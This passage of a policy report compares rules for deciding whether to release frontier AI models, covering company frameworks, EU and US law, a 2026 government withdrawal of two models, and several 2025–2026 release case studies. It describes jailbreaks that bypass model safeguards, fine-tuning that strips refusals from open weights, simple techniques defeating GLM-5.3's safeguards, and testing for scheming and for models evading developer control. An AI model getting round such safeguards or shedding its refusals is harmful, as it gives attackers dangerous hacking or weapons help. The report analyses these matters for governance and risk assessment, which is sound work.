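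The second company could still remove dangerous biology from the training data, train a new model, and publish the new weights if testers couldn't restore the capability through further training. But the veto would still work as a ban on publishing the original model. The company could also share the original weights with a small group of vetted researchers, but this would give up most of what makes open weights attractive.

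The outside world might also become safer, for instance if companies that sell synthetic DNA screened their customers better. This would make no difference under a pure capability threshold, because the model's capabilities would be unchanged. Meta's approach is somewhat more flexible, since Meta may consider whether an attacker could get the necessary laboratory and materials. Even so, an open-weight developer would have to rely on others to make its model safe.

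Mistakes are also harder to correct with open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall them. OpenAI treats the result of any single capability test as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release. An open-weight developer therefore has to be confident before release that its safeguards will withstand techniques nobody has invented yet.

These limits still allow some open-weight releases. Under Meta's framework, a model at the moderate level or below needs no special safeguards against catastrophic misuse, and the company can publish its weights. But if the limits stay fixed while models improve, more of the best models will exceed them. Companies that sell hosted access would then face repeated delays, and those that publish weights might have to host their best models or keep them private.

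## What laws and regulators require

Developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Laws are harder to change, so a legal limit might hold when a company's promise does not. However, few laws set such a limit. The European Union requires developers of the most advanced models to keep risks acceptable, but leaves them to propose what "acceptable" means. California and New York mainly require developers to publish their rules and follow them. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without publishing a limit.

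### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu (now Z.AI), signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". According to the UK government, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

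The commitment that AI companies signed in Seoul is a conditional veto that does not take benefits into account. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its safeguards are adequate, so there is no common limit. Nobody can penalise a company for breaking the commitment. Anthropic's current policy names no fixed level of risk that would block a release, which is hard to reconcile with the commitment it signed.

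### Europe tests each risk and the total

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a stricter test for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Under Article 9(5), the provider must reduce risks as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk must then be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. A hiring tool could therefore fail the test because its overall risk is too high, even if the risk from each hazard is acceptable.

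Article 9(5) of the AI Act doesn't mention benefits, whereas the EU's regulation on medical devices accepts risks "when weighed against the benefits to the patient". This difference suggests that a high-risk system's benefits can't excuse an unacceptable risk. Article 9(5) is best read as a conditional veto that covers the total risk as well as the risk from each hazard.

It rarely decides whether a company may release a large language model, because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the European Commission describes as voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how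 the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer first identifies its model's systemic risks, which always include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each of these four, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. The developer must also justify how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

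The developer then applies these criteria with a safety margin, which must allow for tests that underestimate the model, capabilities that improve after testing, and people who get around the safeguards. If the risks are acceptable, the developer may proceed. If not, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The Code therefore tests each risk and the total. If a developer allows $30 billion a year of expected harm in each domain and $60 billion overall, the invented Model A fails on biology alone, with $40 billion of expected harm. The invented Model B passes in every domain, but its total of $70 billion exceeds the overall limit, so the Code would block it even though an ordinary veto rule would allow it. However, the Code has no method for adding up risks as different as a pandemic and mass manipulation.

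The Code doesn't list benefits among the factors for this decision. A developer might argue that benefits still affect which risks are acceptable, since the Code's objectives include promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI. That argument works better for setting the tiers than for excusing a model that exceeds them. The Code is also a conditional veto, because the developer may proceed only if the risks themselves are acceptable, and like other vetoes it doesn't require a model to be useful.

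The main weakness is that the developer writes the tiers. But a regulator can challenge them, which nobody could do under the Seoul commitments. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, but it is still subject to the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

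### The 2024 report on open weights

The US government's most thorough study of open weights used net balancing. President Biden ordered the study in 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024. NTIA assessed the marginal risks and benefits of open weights compared with closed models and existing tools such as search engines. It weighed the danger of misuse against gains in competition, research and access to the technology.

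NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting the publication of weights nor ruled out restricting it later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with indicators chosen in advance, and act if the risks grew. This put the burden of proof on people who wanted restrictions, as the industry letter did in July 2026.

The NTIA report assessed open weights as a category, did not judge any particular model, and was only advisory. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and no current rule depends on the report's conclusions.

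### State laws that enforce a company's own rule

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect a year later. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that both laws focus on transparency and reporting rather than restricting deployment.

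Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. This definition determines which risks a developer has to assess and write about, but a risk that meets it doesn't block a release.

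Neither law contains a veto or a balancing test, but both can make a company's own rule binding. The final New York text, published by the New York State Senate, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that defines its thresholds. A company must therefore follow its framework whether it contains a conditional veto or calls for weighing risks against benefits, so the same law enforces different rules for OpenAI and Anthropic.

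These requirements may not achieve much. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and New York at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. The laws' main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the highest fine for a single violation is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue. A developer can also weaken its framework, though in California it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

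The ban on false statements may matter more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models. The state also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. A company that quietly ignored its own veto would be breaking the law in two ways.

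The version of New York's law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 went much further. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Hochul signed on condition that legislators amend the law, and the amended version of 27 March 2026 removed both the ban and a requirement for annual independent audits. California's legislature had passed a similar ban in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Under the two states' current laws, a developer may release a model however dangerous it is, as long as the developer makes the required disclosures and follows its own framework.

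### Why "unreasonable" usually means balancing

The ban that New York dropped sounds like a veto. An American court would probably have read it as a balancing test, because of what "unreasonable" means in the law of negligence. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a standard summary of American case law, treats a risk as unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the act that creates it. Judge Learned Hand put a similar idea into a formula in 1947. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution and

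B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a filter costing $50 million would remove a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $100 million, so a developer that leaves out the filter is negligent. If the filter cost $200 million, leaving it out would be reasonable under this formula.

When the precaution is to withhold the model altogether, the burden includes every benefit that people lose. The developer of Model A could therefore have argued that a biological harm of 40 was reasonable given benefits of 120. A court might have replied that a less burdensome precaution was available. For open weights, the obvious alternative is hosted access, and a developer would have had to explain why publishing the weights added enough benefit to justify the added risk.

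Legislators can give "unreasonable" a different meaning if they do so explicitly. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products under a law on chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency hadn't properly considered costs and less burdensome alternatives. Congress changed the law in 2016, and the agency must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs. New York's ban had no such instruction, so developers could have weighed a model's benefits when deciding whether its risk was unreasonable.

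The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* retains some negligence language in a statement that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. This statement describes what legislators hope for and does not prohibit any release.

### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told federal agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then set a threshold, and any model above it would be a "covered frontier model".

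Crossing this threshold doesn't block a release. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government would also help choose those partners, to protect critical infrastructure. Trump's order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. As written, the order is neither a veto nor a balancing test, and it addresses only the risk of cyberattack.

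### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later the government stopped two models anyway. Newsday reported that Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week as a limited version of Mythos 5, which it let only a few organisations use. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners at such short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone.

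The Commerce Department based its order on export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two grounds, a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security and an "unacceptable risk of diversion" to foreign military intelligence. Using either against a hosted model was new. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and a bill before Congress would have given it authority over remote access, which implies that it lacked that authority. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

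According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, another US company had warned officials about a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. Researchers had supposedly used it to gain unrestricted access to Fable's ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic, however, said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

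Anthropic also objected to the standard the decision implied. Before the launch, testers from the US and British governments and several private organisations had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. Narrow jailbreaks already exist for every safeguard in the industry. Anthropic argued that a rule requiring a model's withdrawal over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by every leading developer.

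If that was the government's standard, Anthropic was right about the consequence, because no developer can promise perfect safeguards. But the government might have had a narrower reason. A small gap in the safeguards is more worrying when the model is unusually good at hacking, and officials may have feared what the next jailbreak would expose. Anthropic argued from marginal risk, saying that the jailbreaks it had seen gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell which side was right without knowing what the government measured and what it compared the result with.

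On 26 June the government relaxed the order to allow certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the weaker model, stayed offline. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

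### A veto without a published limit

The withdrawal had the force of a veto. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product within hours because of concern about one risk domain, whatever they were using it for. The withdrawal was also temporary, as a conditional veto should be. But a veto rule needs a limit, and the government published neither a limit nor the condition for lifting the order.

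Benefits may have played a part. The first organisations to regain access were those defending power grids and similar systems, and they got Mythos, the more dangerous of the two models. This suggests that officials weighed its value to defenders against the risk of misuse, at least when deciding whom to exempt.

Without a published limit, the episode lacked most of what supporters like about vetoes. Anthropic couldn't have tested its model against the rule beforehand, outsiders couldn't check whether officials had applied it correctly, and rivals couldn't tell whether it covered them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that it wasn't clear why the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the dispute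 was the real motive. A published limit would have made that suspicion easier to test. A wider review might have helped too, but S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

There are reasons for some secrecy. A detailed account of a jailbreak could help attackers repeat it, and officials who think they have found an urgent danger can't wait for a consultation. Neither reason prevents the government from publishing a general standard afterwards. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It recommends that Congress let the executive temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic had similarly said on the day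 of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. The government approved a broad release less than two weeks later. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Think tanks on the left and right criticised the arrangement. The Center for American Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), respectively, both concluded that the "voluntary" programme was really an involuntary system of preapproval.

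Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It is also unclear which models the framework covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The framework might contain a precise limit, but only the government and the people it has shown the document to would know.

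A bill in Congress, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), would take a more open-ended approach. Licensed outside organisations would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". As with the European rules, much would depend on what "acceptable" means.

| Instrument | Type of rule | What it tests | Do benefits count? | Who sets the limit |
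|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Conditional veto | Each severe risk | No | Each company |
| AI Act, Article 9(5) | Conditional veto | Each hazard and the total | Not mentioned | The provider, under a regulator's supervision |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Conditional veto | Each systemic risk and the total | Not listed | The developer, under the Commission's supervision |
| NTIA report, 2024 | Net balancing, as advice | Marginal risks of open weights | Yes | Nobody |
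| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | Neither | Whatever the developer's framework tests | Only if the framework counts them | Each developer |
| Original RAISE Act | Probably balancing | Critical harm | Probably | The courts |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Neither | Cyber capability | No | The National Security Agency, in secret |
| Commerce letter, 12 June 2026 | Veto with no published limit | Apparently cyber risk | Unclear | The Commerce Department |

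### Where these rules leave open weights

The June order worked because Anthropic hosted both models. It could not have reached copies that people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of some advanced models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

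European law applies to open-weight models before release. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them, so it allows publication, which Anthropic's old security standard in effect ruled out. Developers must still determine that the risks are acceptable before they publish, and they can't count on the Code's remedy of recalling the model later.

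State laws in the United States treat hosted and open-weight models alike, so a developer whose own framework permits publication can publish the weights once it has made the required disclosures. The federal framework lets the government examine a model before release, but a developer that wants to publish its weights can decline, at least formally.

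## Release decisions of 2025 and 2026

Six releases between August 2025 and August 2026 were documented publicly in enough detail to compare with the rules that companies had published. Four were open-weight and two were hosted. Anthropic and Z.ai each held a model back because it was good at hacking. But Anthropic said its safety framework hadn't required the delay, and Z.ai published its model's weights about two weeks later.

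### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Under its Preparedness Framework, a finding of high capability would probably have stopped the release, because OpenAI could not have relied on safeguards that attackers can remove through further training.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach a high capability in cybersecurity or in biology and chemistry, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

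In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it further on biology and on hacking.

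In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model below the high level, on one internal test and lower on the others. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

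OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached high capability in either domain. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the released version's level. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to publish.

In biology, gpt-oss was only a little behind a model over the limit, ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had launched less than three weeks earlier and treated as having a high biological capability. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that better tools, or more training on biology texts, might have drawn more capability out of gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets before training, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that cut.

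The comparison with other open models probably errs in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the other models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and may have overstated gpt-oss's lead.

The testers did not weigh any benefits of release, and they say the final decision involved more than their tests. Based on the published evidence, OpenAI applied a conditional veto and the model passed. Nobody outside the company can know whether it would have cancelled the release if the model had failed.

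### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders could use that ability to find and fix flaws, but Anthropic feared that broad access would also speed up attacks.

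Anthropic's safety framework did not require this restriction. In a footnote to the model's system card, which reports test results, the company says the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

According to the system card, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research under the policy, but not the risk from cyberattacks. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new kinds of biological weapons would have stayed low even if everyone could use the model. Version 2.2 of the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks either, so Anthropic's old promise to withhold unsafe models would not have required it to withhold this one on cyber grounds.

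Readers disagreed about the footnote. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took it to mean that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might have found a specific danger outside the risks the policy covers. Both can be true, since the policy had no limit in the domain that mattered and so didn't control the release.

*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* instead criticizes the company for not publishing an analysis of the model's risks at the time its policy required. The complaint is about timing, since the system card contains such an analysis.

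Anthropic's reasoning was closer to net balancing than to a veto. The company considered what both attackers and defenders could do with the model, then chose a form of access that favoured defenders. It didn't publish an estimate of how much the model would help either group. Anthropic later reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't show how many attacks the restriction prevented.

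### The basis for releasing Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 with restricted access. The two models have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer this level of capability to everyone once it could reliably prevent misuse. In its launch post for Fable 5, it called the new safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

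The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic made the classifiers overcautious so that it could release the model sooner. The classifiers diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, but fewer than 5% of sessions involved any switch to another model.

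Participants in a bug bounty, who were paid to look for weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short test. Another tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful hacking requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

The biological evidence was less reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judges that the model falls short of the threshold for new weapons, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It thinks the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if there were no safeguards. It rates the remaining risk from new weapons as low, but very uncertain and higher than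 for any previous model.

That judgment also depended on Anthropic's recent rewording of the threshold, which now required a model to replace scarce experts. Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold as worded in April, depending on how destructive the resulting weapons could be. Neither version would automatically have blocked the release, and Anthropic added stricter biology safeguards even though it judged the model to be below the threshold.

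Anthropic applied something very close to a conditional veto less than four months after largely removing one from its policy. It withheld a dangerous capability from the public until it had safeguards it trusted. The launch post describes benefits, including parts of drug design that went about ten times faster, but Anthropic did not present them as a reason to accept weaker safeguards. It gave up some of those benefits by diverting legitimate biology questions. Three days after the launch, the US government forced both models offline, apparently because it trusted the safeguards less than Anthropic did.

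### Inkling and the comparison with existing models

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published the weights of its model Inkling on 15 July 2026. The company's main test was whether the release would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that it chose this test because Inkling was not among the most capable models.

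Thinking Machines Lab ran its own evaluations of Inkling, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to estimate its worst-case capabilities. Among the outside organisations, FAR.AI looked for dangerous skills in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The lab also considered whether Inkling might make existing dangers easier to exploit, for example because it accepts images and audio and is easy to customise.

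In its internal tests, Thinking Machines Lab found that Inkling's results were in line with those of other open models. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that the model posed no risk of material uplift beyond what was already available. The company acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests presented as role-play. It recommends that businesses using the model add their own filters, but these would not restrain an attacker with a private copy.

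This was a veto based on marginal risk. A large added risk would presumably have changed the decision, but Thinking Machines Lab did not publish an absolute level of danger at which it would have withheld the model. Wallace and colleagues had warned against relying only on marginal risk, citing the same slippery slope as Raman and colleagues.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that open weights let people inspect and change the choices a developer has made, and that they keep expertise from becoming concentrated in a few companies. These are arguments for open models in general. The company did not estimate what benefits Inkling itself would add, or use these arguments to justify a risk it had found.

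### Kimi K3's fixed release date

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model in mid-July 2026. The company promised in *Kimi K3* (2026) to publish the full weights by 27 July. It was working with partners on technical details in the meantime, and said it would release more information about its evaluations with the weights.

Four days before that deadline, British and American government testers published a preliminary assessment. K3's safeguards had failed to stop it from taking part in offensive cyber operations, according to the trade publication Forkast. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, scored the model at 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building working attacks on real software flaws. The previous best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had scored about 24%.

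Moonshot still published the weights on 27 July, the date it had committed to before the government assessment came out. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that a technical report accompanied the weights.

The release could still have been reasonable. K3 was well behind the best hosted models at hacking, and a developer using net balancing might have decided that the model's low price and usefulness outweighed the added danger. But Moonshot's launch announcement explained the timetable in terms of technical preparation rather than a comparison of harms and benefits.

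### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and postponed publishing its weights because of the model's hacking skills. "Cyber capability developed faster than we expected", the company wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. Among the models Z.ai tested, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

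Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia works with Z.ai on risk management, so it isn't a neutral source. Still, Z.ai's delay is the clearest case here of a developer narrowing an open-weight release because of one risk.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights under a permissive licence after two weeks of evaluation with selected security partners, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model card contains many capability scores but no safety assessment, so readers can't tell from it what the partners found or what result would have kept the weights private.

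Z.ai told reporters that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training carries over to downloaded copies, and OpenAI had shown with gpt-oss that a well-funded attacker could remove refusals almost completely.

GLM-5.3 also shows a weakness in OpenAI's earlier test. Wallace and colleagues found that extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. A year later, Z.ai more than doubled its model's ExploitBench score without changing GLM-5.2's base model. Anyone with enough data, skill and computing power could, in principle, have attempted the same with the published weights of GLM-5.2. A worst-case test shows what people can do with the training methods available at the time, but the weights stay public as those methods improve.

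### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reports Anthropic's own tests of the Chinese model. Anthropic found that, like Mythos Preview, the model was good at building complete cyberattacks without human help. Simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but did not work on Claude models with safeguards.

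Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. They also say defenders can benefit, but don't estimate whether the benefit is larger than the harm.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its finding about capability has independent support from CAISI, which 12 days earlier had described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The comparison of safeguards is less informative, because better refusals would mainly have stopped people without the skill or money to retrain the model. The decision to publish a model with those capabilities at all was more important.

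Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

The lack of known attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but attackers can run an open model privately and have no reason to reveal which one they used. A month is also a short time to investigate an attack and publish the results. For now, neither the lack of known attacks nor Anthropic's laboratory tests can establish whether publication did more harm than good.

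### Whether any veto stopped a release

| Model | Main risk domain | Stated basis for the decision | Result | Were benefits counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Biology and cyberattack | Below high capability even after retraining | Open weights | Not in the published tests |
| Mythos Preview | Cyberattack | Useful to both attackers and defenders | Selected partners only | Yes, without figures |
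| Fable 5 | Cyberattack and biology | Safeguards strong enough for general use | Hosted, open to everyone | Described but not weighed against the risk |
| Inkling | Several, including weapons and cyberattack | No material added risk over existing open models | Open weights | Only for open models in general |
| Kimi K3 | Cyberattack, according to government testers | A date promised at launch | Open weights | Unclear |
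| GLM-5.3 | Cyberattack | Evaluation with security partners | Open weights after two weeks | Unclear |

None of these cases shows a published limit stopping a developer from releasing a model it wanted to release. OpenAI's limit came closest to being tested, because gpt-oss could have failed. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview deprived potential customers of much more, but the company's written rules did not require it.

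This is weak evidence that vetoes never bind. A developer that expects a model to fail may never plan to publish its weights, or may cancel the plan without telling anyone, and six well-known releases can't show how often this happens. OpenAI published gpt-oss while keeping its more capable models behind an API, and its limit on high capabilities may have influenced that choice.

The cases show that companies can hold back without a formal veto. Anthropic acted on a danger that its policy didn't cover, which a company following only its written thresholds would not have done. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't predict decisions made outside any rule.

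The release decisions of 2025 and 2026 also show little sign of full net balancing. No developer published an estimate of total harms and total benefits, even when releasing model weights that it could not later withdraw. Anthropic came closest when it considered the value of Mythos Preview to defenders, but it used that value to decide who should have access rather than whether the model was good for society overall.

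### Restricted access as a third choice

A developer can limit who uses a hosted model, or which subjects they use it for, instead of withholding it entirely. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to certain users, and it limited Fable 5 by subject, so any customer could still use the full model for accounting or programming.

A veto takes much less away from users when the developer can block only the dangerous capability instead of the whole model. Most users then lose very little, as the low rate of switching to Opus 4.8 suggests. Anthropic also planned to let some biomedical researchers use the model without its biology safeguards while keeping its hacking safeguards in place, so the same model could have different limits for different people.

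Restricted access also has drawbacks. Anthropic decides who counts as a trusted defender, and a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains important software may find it harder to get access than a large company does. To help detect misuse, Anthropic also requires 30 days of data retention for business customers who use its most capable models, and some customers may not accept this requirement. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

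The restriction also loses value as other models catch up. According to AISI, the best open model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Anthropic's partners had less than five months with Mythos Preview before anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at building exploits in Anthropic's tests. Defenders need to find flaws, write patches and persuade people to install them within that time.

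With open weights, a developer can restrict access only before publication. Thinking Machines Lab recommends using that period to let defenders prepare, and widening access only when the evidence supports it. It also wants to know whether developers can remove dangerous knowledge without making a model less intelligent, which would restrict an open-weight model in a way similar to Fable 5's blocked subjects. OpenAI tried this by cutting biology data from gpt-oss, with no clear effect. Until developers have a removal method that works and that retraining doesn't undo, publishing the weights gives everyone the same access, including people the developer would have turned away if it had hosted the model.

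## Whether risks and benefits can be measured well enough

Net balancing requires estimating every important harm and benefit of a model on a common scale, and supporters of a veto doubt that anyone can do this well enough to base a release decision on it. A veto needs one measurement, which has to be reliable only near the limit. If the limit is 25 points, it doesn't matter whether a model scores 2 or 6. Supporters of net balancing can reply that a veto based on a precise measurement of the wrong thing still blocks useful models and passes dangerous ones.

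Biological weapons are a good test case for this dispute because researchers have run several controlled trials of how much AI helps people with the relevant biology.

### Exams and written plans

The easiest way to measure a model's biological skill is to test it on exam questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Such exams are becoming less useful for comparing models because AI systems quickly approach full marks on most public ones, according to the research group Epoch AI. A high score also doesn't establish how much a model would help someone make a weapon in practice. Mythos 5 got 56% on a virology test where experts average 22%, yet Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model could significantly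 help people with basic training make a known weapon.

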